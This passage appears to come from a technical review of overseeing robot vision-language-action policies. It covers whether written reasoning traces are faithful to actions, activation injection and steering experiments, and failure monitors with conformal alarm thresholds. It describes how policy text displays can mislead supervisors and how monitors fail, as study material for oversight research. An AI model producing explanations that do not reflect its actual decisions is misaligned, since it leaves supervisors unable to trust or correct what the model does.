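Here A is the action after the full trace, Aᵢ is the action after i items, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. This score is called action faithfulness. A score near zero means the policy would have done nearly the same thing without the remaining items, while a high score means the action depended on them.

The score was notably low when the policy wrote no reasoning at all, meaning that its action without a trace was already close to its action with one. Duan and colleagues suggest this is because the policy started from OpenVLA, a VLA that had learned to act without reasoning. High scores later in the trace are harder to interpret because a half-finished trace is unusual input, and the gibberish results suggest that unusual input can change an action even if the policy doesn't use its meaning.

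Duan and colleagues ran this test to check that a faster version of ECoT had not broken the link between the text and the robot's motion. Writing the full trace took so long that the original policy needed 5.0 seconds for each action in simulation and 5.6 seconds on a real arm. Much of that text hardly changes from one action to the next; only 8.4% of the plan's content was new, for example. Fast ECoT keeps the previous trace and rewrites all of its items at once instead of one after another. An asynchronous version acts on whatever text is ready instead of waiting for the rewriting to finish.

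| Version | Seconds per action, simulation | Success, simulation (%) | Seconds per action, real arm | Success, real arm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ECoT | 5.00 | 70.3 | 5.56 | 64.0 |
| Fast ECoT | 2.16 | 80.0 | 2.48 | 63.3 |
| Fast ECoT, asynchronous | 0.69 | 77.5 | 0.72 | 70.0 |

Fast ECoT had about the same faithfulness scores as the original ECoT for most items. The asynchronous version generally scored lower, probably because its actions and text came from different moments. It was also the fastest version and did best on the real arm, so an engineer who chose by speed and success would pick the version whose text had the weakest link to its motion. The newest text on a supervisor's screen also might not be the text that the current action used.

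### Acting first and explaining afterwards

The order of text and action can also be reversed. Lin and colleagues trained their driving model to output its decision first and its explanation second:

P(a, r | o) = P(a | o) × P(r | a, o)

where r is the explanation. In the car-park task, this order scored 74.50%, compared with 72.14% for thinking first and 73.49% for a model that never wrote traces. Since the explanation came too late to affect the decision, its advantage over the model without traces must come from training. Learning to explain seems to have improved how the network reads a scene. This is a clear case of reasoning that is useful without being faithful.

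Lin and colleagues trained OpenVLA on 90 simulated manipulation tasks. It succeeded in 67.1% of trials when it reasoned first and in 69.2% when it acted first. In earlier work, OpenVLA without reasoning traces succeeded in 62.0%. Lin and colleagues did not try wrong traces on the manipulation tasks, so these results don't show whether performance would collapse as it did in the car-park test.

They also warn that the two orders differ in training as well as in use. A model that thinks first learns to choose actions from correct traces but must later rely on its own imperfect ones, while a model that acts first learns to choose from the image and the instruction alone. To separate the two effects in driving, they trained one model on an equal mix of both orders. It scored 74.04% when it acted first and 71.71% when it thought first, so the order in use affects performance even when the training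 is the same. They report no such comparison for manipulation, so the two-point gap there might come entirely from training. Better traces also narrow the gap. With shorter traces that covered only the relevant signs, the model that thought first scored 73.85% in the car parks, so the debate about performance remains open.

If a robot writes its explanation after choosing an action, a supervisor cannot change that action by correcting the explanation. For example, a robot might start closing the microwave and then write that the bread is inside. A supervisor who sees the bread on the counter can correct the sentence, but the door will keep closing because the action never depended on it. The correction could affect the next action only if the system feeds the text back into its input. The supervisor can still stop the robot or give it a new instruction. The explanation may help by showing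 that something is wrong, but it may also give a good reason that played no part in the choice.

The explanation may also arrive late. OpenVLA's explanations averaged 172 tokens (words or pieces of words) and its actions averaged seven. If the robot moves as soon as the action is ready, it starts before the explanation exists. Lin and colleagues present this as an advantage because, when speed matters, the robot can skip the explanation and get its action about 26 times sooner.

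### Rejecting motion that does not match the plan

Engineers can also have the robot write its text before it moves and add a check that the motion matches the text. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds such a check to a version of the VLA π0 that writes its plan, what it has done so far and what it needs to do next. On tasks like those in its training, most failures came from the motion, and in one test its plans were correct every time. The robot might, for example, grasp the cream cheese after writing that it will pick up the soup. This is the worst case for a supervisor who relies on the display, because it shows a correct plan while the arm does something else.

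Their method, SEAL, works in three stages for each new step of the plan:

1. The policy generates up to ten different motions for the step.
2. Each motion runs in its own copy of the simulator, which shows how the scene would look afterwards.
3. GPT-4o compares the resulting images with the written step, and the robot carries out the first motion that passes.

The table shows the percentage of simulated trials that succeeded after training on the largest dataset, with 50 trials for each task.

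| Test | π0 without a plan | π0 with a plan | With a plan and SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 85 | 89 | 97 |
| Reworded instructions | 73 | 86 | 95 |
| New background and camera angle | 28 | 25 | 45 |
| New combinations of familiar steps | 16 | 38 | 53 |

Wu and colleagues call a mismatch between the written plan and the outcome a lack of faithfulness, so their definition is closer to the behavioural sense. But GPT-4o's check also gives the text some control over the robot's actions that it lacked before. If the written step changed from "pick up the soup" to "pick up the butter", GPT-4o would approve different motions, even if the policy itself ignored the words. The whole system can therefore be more faithful than the policy alone.

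That control extends only to motions the policy proposes. When trained on the smallest dataset, the policy succeeded on 16% of the new combinations with SEAL and 18% without it, presumably because few of the ten candidate motions were any good. GPT-4o also misjudged whether the gripper was touching an object, and it did worse when one object hid another.

The average computing time was 147 milliseconds per step of motion with one candidate and 347 with ten. Some waits were much longer than these averages, because each answer from GPT-4o took 7 to 10 seconds. The policy kept generating other candidates during these waits, but a real robot could not start a new step of its plan until at least one answer had arrived. It would also need a substitute for the copied simulators, such as a learned model that predicts what each motion will do. If that model wrongly predicted that a motion would put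 the bread inside the microwave, the bread could end up on the floor even though the motion had passed the check.

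## What the low-level policy computes inside

SEAL tries several motions for each written step because the policy doesn't always do what the step describes. Any robot with a readable subtask can have this problem. If bread on the counter always went into the open microwave during training, the low-level policy may still put the bread in after a supervisor changes the subtask to "close the microwave".

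Researchers can reveal this fault just by changing the subtask and watching the arm. To find out how it arises, they study the network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes between input and output. For example, the action expert that generates π0.5's motion has 18 layers, and each layer computes 1,024 numbers for each of the 50 commands in an action chunk.

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, trained to predict something the researchers already know about each example, such as how wide the gripper is open. If the prediction is accurate, the information is present in the network, but the policy may not use it.

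A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation h as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each entry d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and z is its strength. Only a few strengths, often 64, are nonzero at any moment. For example, one feature might be active whenever the gripper has just missed an object. Nobody names the features in advance, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one means.

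Activation injection overwrites the activations in one run of a policy with activations recorded in another. For instance, a researcher could record the activations while a robot puts bread on a plate, then insert them in a run where the robot is told to close the microwave.

### Injecting one task into another

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) used all of these tools on six policies in more than 420,000 rollouts, or attempts at a task, nearly all in simulation. Five were VLAs: π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT (OFT for short), X-VLA, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5. The sixth, ACT, takes no instruction and served as a control.

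In the main experiment, the researchers recorded a policy's activations during a successful attempt at task A. They then gave the policy the scene and instruction for task B, and at every time step replaced its activations with the ones recorded at the same step of task A. In π0.5, they replaced the output of the last two layers of the action expert.

To decide which task the motion resembled, they compared actions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If a is the action after injection, and a_A and a_B are the normal actions for the two tasks, then

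Δ = cos(a, a_A) − cos(a, a_B)

A positive Δ means the motion is closer to task A. Values between −0.05 and 0.05 count as ties. The override rate is the share of motions closer to A, excluding ties. By this measure, π0.5 followed the path of task A in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes and completed task B in only 2.6%.

Leaving out ties can make an effect look stronger than it is, so Grant and colleagues also report rates that assign every step to whichever task is closer. The table gives both kinds of rate as percentages. For X-VLA and GR00T, the comparison in the last column uses the gripper's velocity instead of the full action.

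| Policy | Override rate without ties | Override rate with ties |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| OFT | 96.4 | 77.9 |
| X-VLA | 99.8 | 52.8 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0 | 6.7 |
| SmolVLA | 52.1 | 52.1 |

The figure for SmolVLA combines 78.6% when the injection went into its action expert with 25.6% when it went into its VLM. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to the way it interleaves the two parts. But the intervention was also weaker, because they could replace only part of what each SmolVLA layer passes on. GR00T's rate ranged from 85.6% on one group of tasks to 33.3% on long ones.

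Random changes of the same size left π0.5 with no clear preference for either task, so disruption alone doesn't explain the result. Grant and colleagues conclude that the activations encode a "coordinate-bound motor program", a path to fixed positions in the workspace. If the activations encoded a general instruction such as "pick up the cup", the policy should have applied it to the cup in the new scene.

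The 99.6% is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The last two layers come just before the output, so once they are replaced, the new scene and instruction can barely affect the robot's actions. π0.5 builds each action chunk by refining random noise, and when the researchers also reused the noise from the recording, the policy output exactly the recorded actions. The experiment is therefore close to playing back a recording, and it shows that π0.5's last layers already specify a particular movement, but not that the policy normally ignores where things are. In a less extreme test that blended recorded and current activations equally, the motion was still closer to task A in 34 of 35 episodes.

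The same reservation applies to the test on a real arm, a UR10e running π0.5. When the arm was instructed to stack blocks but injected with activations recorded while it put a soft toy in a bowl, it completed the toy task in 18 of 26 rollouts. With the tasks swapped, it followed the injected task in all 26. The experimenters then moved the object 10–15 cm from its recorded position. In 50 of 50 rollouts, the arm went to the old position, closed its gripper on empty air or on whatever block was there, and released at the recorded position. Without injection, the same policy reached for the object in its new place, so it was using its cameras.

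Runs without any injection give better evidence that π0.5 relies on remembered positions. Grant and colleagues cite the LIBERO-PRO benchmark, where moving the objects lowered π0.5's success from 92–98% to 8–38%, depending on the group of tasks. In such a failure, a display would show the correct instruction and the object would be in plain view, but the gripper would go to the wrong place.

### Taking the instruction away

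Grant and colleagues also ran the VLAs with an empty instruction. On a suite of ten tasks that share one scene, π0.5's success rate fell from 93.2% to 6.0%. On a suite of long tasks, where the scene often shows which task to do, it fell only from 86.0% to 56.6%.

The next table shows how much this depends on the policy and the scene. It gives success rates in percent and compares each policy with its own control runs, so the figures for π0.5 differ slightly from those above.

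| Policy | Shared scene, correct instruction | Shared scene, empty instruction | Varied objects, correct instruction | Varied objects, empty instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 92.6 | 5.8 | 91.0 | 31.6 |
| OFT | 98.0 | 12.0 | 100.0 | 96.0 |
| X-VLA | 94.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 97.0 | 0.0 | 93.0 | 70.0 |
| SmolVLA | – | – | 89.2 | 0.0 |

SmolVLA seems to need its instruction, but a version trained for another benchmark, MetaWorld, succeeded in 82% of easy tasks without an instruction and 85% with one. How much a policy uses its instruction therefore depends on its training data as well as its design.

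The results with wrong instructions are more worrying than those with missing ones. When the instruction named the wrong object, GR00T still completed the original task in 50% of episodes with varied objects and 47% of long episodes. X-VLA did so in 60–90% of episodes with varied objects. When instructed not to do a task, π0.5 did it in 29 of 30 episodes. The training instructions probably contained few prohibitions, so the policy had little chance to learn what "do not" means. An operator may still expect those words to work.

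If π0.5 completes 56.6% of these long tasks without an instruction, many of its successes with one would probably have happened anyway. In those runs, the instruction on the screen accurately describes what the robot does but has little to do with causing it, and a person watching may mistake it for the reason. The instruction stops being an accurate description when somebody asks for an unusual step in a familiar scene, which is when a supervisor most needs the instruction to control what the robot does.

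Training data can make a low-level policy use its subtask instruction. When the microwave is open with the bread inside, a policy that can't tell hot bread from cold needs the instruction to choose between closing the door and taking the bread out. When the bread is still on the counter, the robot in the demonstrations always puts it in the microwave next, so the policy can ignore the instruction. An engineer can change this by adding demonstrations in which the robot closes the empty microwave instead.

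More varied data may also reduce memorisation in general. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) found some features that matched kinds of movement or object and others that matched single training episodes. Fine-tuning on small datasets strengthened these memorised features, while larger datasets promoted general ones.

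### Where the instruction goes

A policy that doesn't act on its instruction may still have processed it. In every VLA Grant and colleagues tested, a linear probe on the late layers identified the kind of prompt with over 99% accuracy, even though changing the prompt often had little effect on behaviour. A display built on such a probe would show the supervisor's instruction correctly while the robot did something else.

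To test whether this information could control the robot, Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with filler words of the same length. They then added a single direction to the activations at an early layer of π0.5's VLM. The direction was the average difference between the activations under the true instruction and under the filler.

With this edit, π0.5 completed the intended task in 113 of 150 episodes. It succeeded in 139 with the true instruction, 12 with the filler alone and 6 with a random direction of the same size. Somewhat different edits worked on SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T, but not on OFT. The VLM therefore holds a signal that can select the task when the prompt contains no conflicting instruction. Grant and colleagues did not test whether the signal could override one.

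### Features that match the numbers but break the policy

Sparse autoencoders offer more detail than a probe with a single output, but a misleading autoencoder can score well on the usual test. That test measures R², the share of the variation in the original activations that the autoencoder reproduces.

Grant and colleagues trained some autoencoders on the activations for each of π0.5's 50 commands separately, and others on the average over all 50. They then replaced the original activations with the reconstructions and ran the robot. Success fell from 89.9% to 81.3% with the separate version and to 3.3% with the averaged version, even though the averaged version had an R² above 0.95.

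The 50 sets of activations correspond to 50 consecutive commands, and averaging removes the differences between them. Without those differences, the network can't distinguish approaching an object from gripping it or finishing the task. R² doesn't capture this loss because it measures how well the numbers match, not whether the robot can still act on them. A display of averaged features might show that a grasp was under way but omit the information that determines when the gripper closes.

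OFT also failed with averaged features, but SmolVLA and GR00T did about as well with them as with separate ones, and X-VLA did better with averaged ones. In spot checks on OFT, GR00T and X-VLA, averaged features worked much better when the researchers inserted them by keeping the original activations and adding only the change from the autoencoder. They did not try this on π0.5.

Autoencoders trained without averaging can still lose information the policy needs. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) trained such autoencoders on OpenVLA in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*. At two middle layers, the autoencoders captured at least 99.8% of the variation, but inserting their reconstructions cut the success rate from 68.0% to nearly zero. OpenVLA picks each number in a command from 256 possible values, so a small error inside the network can make it pick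 the wrong one. An engineer therefore has to run the robot to find out whether a set of features captures what the policy needs.

### Steering through internal features

Researchers have also changed how a robot moves by altering its model's activations, without retraining the model. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to its layer's output, and they compared that vector with the model's vocabulary to find which words the neuron makes more likely. They then chose groups of neurons that make words such as "slow" or "high" more likely and held their activations at a fixed value.

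In simulation, OpenVLA's gripper moved about 28% further on average with the "fast" group than with the "slow" group. On a real UR5 arm running another VLA, π0-FAST, the "low" group made the arm carry a toy penguin lower, but the "high" group made little difference. In the speed test, where the arm carried out only the unsteered commands, "slow" reduced the predicted speed and "fast" barely changed it.

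Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, made the adjustment depend on the current situation. They averaged a layer's activations into one list of numbers, x, and trained a linear probe to estimate a property of the robot's behaviour:

v = w · x + b

If v is below the lowest acceptable value, v_min, a controller changes the activations to

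x + (v_min − v) w / ‖w‖²

This is the smallest change that brings the estimate up to v_min. A similar formula brings down an estimate that is too high, and an acceptable estimate needs no change. If the limit on lifting height is 10 cm and the probe estimates 12 cm, the controller shifts the activations just far enough for the probe to read 10 cm. The formula guarantees the probe's reading but not the arm's actual height, so only a trial can show whether the arm stays within the limit.

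Buurmeijer and colleagues tested the controller on π0.5, with 100 simulated rollouts for the wine bottle task and 50 rollouts on a real arm for each of the other tasks. The table shows the percentage of rollouts in which the robot did what they wanted.

| Preferred behaviour | No change | Reworded prompt | Internal steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base | 28 | 40 | 73 |
| Grasp a full coffee mug by its handle | 14 | 46 | 74 |
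| Pick a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52 | 40 | 100 |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48 | 62 | 100 |

Steering added about 1% to the computing time. These are good results, and words alone were not enough for the mug. However, the robot only had to pick up the chosen object, not finish the blender or oven task. Capping motor commands, a much simpler method, also worked well for limiting lifting height. Internal steering is more useful for choosing an object, because a cap on motor commands can't stop the robot from picking up a fork unless the program has the fork's location.

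Jin and colleagues looked for features linked to events in the robot's behaviour, rather than starting from a property somebody had chosen, as both of these methods do. A program marked key points in the gripper's path and grouped the ones that recurred across attempts, such as grasps and releases. It then scored every feature by how sharply it changed at those moments. Removing a single high-scoring feature from OpenVLA lowered the success rate from 68.0% to 48.8% on average, while removing a random one made no difference.

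In π0.5's action expert, removing one high-scoring feature usually reduced success to almost nothing, but so did removing one that was simply very active. Gentler changes were more useful. Amplifying one feature by half made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher in one task, and amplifying another raised the lift by 7.2 cm in a second task. All 50 trials succeeded. However, the first feature came from a random sample, not from the event scores, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear what individual features mean. On a real arm, they kept the strength of their edits within a narrow range because aggressive changes can cause large, dangerous movements. These edits changed how close the arm came to the bag of chips named in the instruction, but could not reliably control which colour of bag it approached.

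Part of the difficulty may be that an ordinary feature is a single direction, while a property such as the gripper's position varies along three. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) tested features made of three directions each. The instruction named one object to put in a basket, and changing two or three features at that noun redirected the robot to another. The robot targeted the other object in all 60 trials and put it in the basket in 93.3% of them, compared with 75.0% when ordinary sparse-autoencoder features were used. The instruction still named the original object, so a person relying on it to monitor the robot would have been wrong about the target in every trial.

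### Oversight without a named subtask

These methods could give an operator some control over an end-to-end policy that has no readable steps. They need no retraining and little extra computing time. With some of them, changing an internal value changes the behaviour in the intended direction, a test of control that many written traces fail. For a preference that someone can specify in advance, such as always taking a mug by its handle, an internal control may work better than a sentence.

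These controls are a poor substitute for a named subtask on a long task. None of these experiments gave a person a readable sequence of steps. An operator could see or adjust the lifting height and still not know that the robot was about to close the microwave with the bread on the counter. Someone must also choose and label each property before the robot runs, or work out what a feature means afterwards, so there may be no control for correcting a mistake that nobody foresaw. Further training can also change what the controls do. Häon and colleagues found that a direction linked to "up" in one model or task may behave differently in another.

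For now, internal features are more useful to engineers than to operators. An engineer can use them to check whether a subtask affects the motor commands, or to add a few specific controls to a robot that already has readable steps. The features can also serve as inputs to an automatic failure detector.

The policy's internal features may also reveal problems that neither a subtask nor a success rate would show. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* identified a feature in π0.5 that was active while the robot recovered from a missed grasp. The experimenters used it to find similar moments in the training data, then retrained the policy so that it did not learn from the actions at those moments, about 1.4% of the total. When they closed the gripper by hand before a grasp, the retrained policy took about 13 seconds to reopen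 it, compared with 3 seconds for the original. Without interference, the retrained policy succeeded in all 20 trials.

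## Detecting a failure and finding its cause

The feature in π0.5 that was active during recovery from a missed grasp could also trigger an alarm. A supervisor of several robots can't watch every grasp, so a monitor computes a score at regular intervals from each robot's images, actions or internal features. It raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The supervisor then knows that something has probably gone wrong but still has to find the cause.

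### What a monitor can measure

Agia and colleagues built a monitor called Sentinel. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes it as combining uncertainty in the robot's actions with a VLM's judgement of whether the task is progressing.

The action signal, STAC, compares action chunks where they overlap. Suppose a policy predicts 50 commands, the robot executes 25, and the policy predicts 50 more. The second half of the old chunk then covers the same moments as the first half of the new one. STAC samples several chunks each time and measures how much the two sets differ over the overlap. A large difference means the predictions for the same moments have changed abruptly. A robot can also fail steadily, such as by pulling repeatedly at a stuck door, and the progress check is useful for such failures.

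*SAFE* (2025) tested STAC on VLAs in simulation and measured its ROC-AUC, the chance that a monitor scores a random failed run above a random successful one. Guessing gives 50%. On tasks not used to train the learned monitors, STAC scored 85% with the policy π0-FAST and 48% with π0. The difference may come from how the policies fail. When π0-FAST failed in these tests, its actions usually became unstable and the arm moved into odd positions, which is what STAC is designed to detect.

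SAFE itself reads the policy's internal features. At each moment t it takes a list of activations, e, from the last layer of the VLA. A small network g turns the list into a number, and SAFE applies the sigmoid σ and adds up the results:

s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

Training raises this total for failed runs and lowers it for successful ones. Each run needs only one label, so nobody has to mark when a failure began. The calculation takes under a millisecond.

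SAFE was tested on a real Franka arm with 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a marker in a cup, using 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. It detected failures much better on the ten tasks that supplied its training data (87% ROC-AUC) than on the other three (64%). In simulation the drop was smaller, from 81% to 78%.

In simulated tests with π0 and π0-FAST, SAFE often raised an alarm before the moment that a person later marked as the failure. Some of this lead exists because annotators waited a few seconds before marking a frozen robot as a failure. With π0-FAST, SAFE flagged 40% of the failures immediately after the first time step. The robot can't have made a mistake by then, so these alarms must respond to something about the scene or the instruction that is associated with failure. They could help someone decide whether to start the task, but they can't identify which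 step will go wrong.

ReAP estimates the risk of failure both now and after the robot's next movement. Its detector estimates the current risk from camera images alone. Its predictor takes the current image features and the action chunk that the policy has just proposed, predicts the features after the movement, and passes them to the same detector. The monitor raises an alarm if either risk crosses its threshold. For example, if the gripper is about to release the bread over the edge of the counter, the current image may look normal while the predicted features already resemble those of failed runs. Unlike SEAL, ReAP does not predict whether the motion matches a written step.

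Liu and colleagues tested whether the predictor used the proposed action by giving it action chunks from other runs of the same task. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successful runs in which it raised no alarm) fell from 76% to 67%, compared with 50% for guessing.

They also compared ReAP with STAC and SAFE on the same runs. The table gives balanced accuracy and the average time of the first alarm in failed runs, both in percent. An alarm time of 40 means the alarm came 40% of the way through the run, and a missed failure counts as 100. The simulated results are averages over five thresholds, and the last row is the average for three tasks, folding a cloth, stacking plates and picking up cubes.

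| Policy and setting | STAC accuracy | STAC alarm | SAFE accuracy | SAFE alarm | ReAP accuracy | ReAP alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | – | – | 68.7 | 64.1 | 77.0 | 32.6 |
| π0, simulation | 57.8 | 23.5 | 86.9 | 37.8 | 86.5 | 39.5 |
| π0.5, simulation | 55.4 | 34.9 | 66.8 | 60.5 | 78.5 | 30.6 |
| Fast-WAM, simulation | 50.6 | 26.9 | 55.9 | 71.9 | 77.9 | 59.2 |
| π0.5, real arm | 62.7 | – | 75.4 | – | 80.4 | – |

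ReAP has the best overall results here, though SAFE matched it on π0. Most of ReAP's accuracy comes from its detector. Adding the predictor changed balanced accuracy by between −1 and +3 points, but made the average alarm come earlier by 5 to 12% of the run. The predictor adds 14 milliseconds to the 67 that π0.5 takes to compute a chunk, whereas STAC's repeated sampling raises the total to 224 milliseconds. For the real-arm test, Liu and colleagues trained ReAP on runs of the same three tasks, so the last row doesn't show how well it would work on a new task.

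STAC has the earliest average alarm time in two rows, but a monitor that raised an alarm at the start of every run would score 0 on alarm time and 50% on accuracy, and STAC's scores are not far from those. Alarm times also don't measure how long a supervisor would have to act, because an alarm 40% of the way through a run may come before or after the mistake.

### What knowing the subtask adds

STAC, SAFE and ReAP do not need a list of subtasks, so they can monitor an end-to-end policy as easily as one with readable steps. This supports the alternative from the first section of leaving the policy unchanged and adding a monitor. However, each method outputs only a single risk score. If the score rises while the robot is heating bread, the supervisor does not learn which step has failed or what the robot should do.

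*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor, developed at Siemens, that gives a more informative alarm. It receives the overall instruction and the latest eight sets of camera images. It outputs the current phase of the task, such as "pick", "handover" or "place", and the probabilities that the robot has failed and that the task is complete. People must label the phases in its training data, but it doesn't need the current subtask as an input when it runs.

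To reduce the labelling needed, Ajith and colleagues first trained the image-processing parts on 25 hours of unlabelled robot recordings. With 52 labelled episodes across four tasks, RoboMonitor identified the phase correctly 93% of the time. Detecting failures was harder, with an average precision of 46% using 52 episodes and 72% using 100. Average precision is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged as the threshold is loosened to catch more failures. Gemini Robotics ER 2, given a few examples but no further training, identified the phase correctly 75% of the time and had an average precision of 33% on failures.

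Phase estimates can also flicker. When Ajith and colleagues trained an ordinary VLM on only the last moment of each window, its estimate changed in 15% of the steps where the true phase had not. Training on every moment, with a penalty for inconsistent answers, reduced this to 5%. A display that jumped between "pick" and "place" would be hard for a supervisor to follow, and a program that used the estimates to choose the next skill could start the wrong one.

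Ajith and colleagues then connected RoboMonitor to a program that chose skills and ran prepared recovery routines. In 40 trials, two real arms packed reels into a tote. The monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, the robot recovered from 13 of those 15, and 35 trials succeeded. In 40 simulated trials of sorting tools, the monitor detected 11 of 12 failures and the robot recovered from all 11. Each estimate took about 0.2 seconds, but Ajith and colleagues do not report how long after a mistake the alarm came. There were no false recoveries in either setting. This is encouraging, but seeing none in 40 trials is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 7% per trial.

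A monitor that is given the intended subtask can also check for a specific result. If the robot closes the microwave while the bread is on the counter, its movements may be smooth, and STAC would have no basis for an alarm. SAFE or ReAP might catch the mistake if their training included similar failures. A checker given the previous subtask, "put the bread in", can check where the bread is. RoboMonitor's phase could serve a similar purpose if a program compared it with the planned step.

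This check can wrongly pass a subtask that the robot hasn't finished. *MobiAgent* (2026), which describes a robot that moves around and manipulates objects, lists these false passes among its main kinds of failure. They often occurred because something blocked the view or the check came at the wrong moment, and they caused later steps to fail. For a supervisor, a false pass is worse than no report, because the display shows an unfinished step as complete.

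### Setting the threshold

A low threshold catches more failures and interrupts more successful runs. Conformal prediction is a way of choosing it from data. An engineer collects n successful runs that the monitor has not trained on and finds the highest score in each. To limit false alarms to a share α of successful runs, the threshold is the k-th smallest of these values, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

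With 99 runs and α = 0.1, k is 90. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks among all the runs. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, so the chance of a false alarm is 10%. This holds for any score, even a useless one, because it depends only on the ranking.

A fixed threshold suits SAFE badly, since its running total rises during successful runs too. SAFE therefore uses a version in which the threshold changes over time:

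δ_t = μ_t + h_t

Here μ_t is the typical score of successful runs at time t, and h_t is a margin wide enough that a new successful run's score stays below δ_t throughout the run with probability 1 − α.

Both versions assume exchangeability, meaning the new run could swap places with any calibration run without changing the probabilities. A new task, a darker kitchen or a retrained policy can break this assumption. SAFE deliberately broke it by setting thresholds on familiar tasks and applying them to new ones. The false-alarm rate stayed close to the target in two of five settings and exceeded it in the other three.

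With n calibration runs, the simple rule can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/(n + 1). *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) had 14 successful runs in unchanged conditions for calibrating a monitor of π0 on a real arm. With 14 runs, the lowest false-alarm rate the simple rule can guarantee is 1 in 15.

SAFECAST aims to make SAFE reliable when conditions change. It adds distracting objects, changes backgrounds or rewords instructions, runs the robot again, and uses the new runs for both training and calibration. The results are F1 scores averaged over a wide range of thresholds. F1 is high only if the monitor catches most failures and most of its alarms are right. With π0-FAST on a real arm, F1 rose from 0.75 for SAFE to 0.81 for SAFECAST. With π0 it rose from 0.41 to 0.54.

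For π0, though, a monitor that labeled every run a failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half the runs failed. SAFECAST scored at most 0.67 across the thresholds the researchers tried. Rajaprakash and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not restore the conformal guarantee when the robot encounters changes that the added runs don't cover. They do not report warning times.

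Even when its assumption holds, conformal prediction limits only how often the monitor raises an alarm during successful runs. It does not guarantee that the monitor will catch any particular share of failures, and α = 0.1 does not mean that an alarm is right 90% of the time.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose a robot does 1,000 runs and 5% of them fail. The monitor catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 10% of successful runs.

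| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Successful runs | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or 32%, are correct. The monitor raises false alarms on a small share of successful runs, but successful runs outnumber failed ones 19 to 1. If half the runs had failed, the same monitor would have raised 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so 90% of its alarms would have been correct.

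Most published tests are closer to the second case. Half of the SAFE team's real runs were failures, and between 20% and 52% of runs failed in the settings Liu and colleagues used. ReAP's balanced accuracy on the real arm was about 80%. If that meant catching 80% of failures and raising no alarm in 80% of successful runs, ReAP would raise 40 correct alarms and 190 false ones in 1,000 runs of a robot that failed 5% of the time. As a robot gets more reliable, a larger share of the alarms will be false unless the monitor also improves.

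Long tasks make false alarms more likely if each step has its own alarm. With seven steps and an independent 10% chance of a false alarm at each, 52% of flawless runs would set off at least one. An engineer can avoid this by setting a single limit for the whole run, as SAFE does, or by setting each step's limit so that false alarms are much rarer.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the response it triggers. An extra look at the gripper takes a second or two. Calling a person over takes longer, and people may stop responding to alarms that are usually wrong. In the example, cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would leave about ten false alarms, and 83% of alarms would be right. This would be worthwhile even if the monitor caught somewhat fewer failures.

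### Four places where an error can start

After a correct alarm, someone has to find the cause of the failure. A robot with readable steps can go wrong in four places, and each needs a different repair.

| Error | Example from the bread task | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The robot registers the bread as inside the microwave when it is on the counter | Compare the recorded facts with the camera image |
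| Choice of skill | The facts are right, but the robot chooses to close the door too early | Work out which step the facts call for |
| Execution | The robot chooses the right step from a good position, but the gripper slips off the handle | Run the skill by itself from its usual starting positions |
| Hand-over | The bread goes in but sticks out, so the door will not close | Run the next skill from where the last one ended |

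The first two checks need a record of what the robot inferred about the scene and which step it chose. ConceptTree's low value for "bread inside microwave" was a perception error that was visible in such a record. An end-to-end policy leaves only video and motor commands, which don't show whether the robot made a wrong choice because it misread the scene or despite reading it correctly.

Hand-over errors are easy to mistake for bad execution because the failure appears in the later skill. If a robot closes the microwave door in 95% of attempts from normal starting positions but in only 60% after putting the bread in, most of the failures come from the earlier skill or the transition, and more practice at closing an empty microwave would not help. For this reason, MobiAgent counts mismatched positions between skills as a separate kind of failure.

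### Replacing one part at a time

To find out which part of a system causes the most failures, an engineer can replace one part with a perfect substitute and measure the change in the failure rate. A person who always names the right next step can stand in for the planner. In simulation, a program can stand in for the skills by moving objects directly to their correct final positions.

Suppose a task has five steps and allows no retries. At every step, the planner must choose correctly, which it does 90% of the time, and the skill must succeed, which it does 80% of the time. All these events are independent.

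| System | Calculation | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.9 × 0.8)⁵ | 19% |
| Perfect planner | 0.8⁵ | 33% |
| Perfect skills | 0.9⁵ | 59% |

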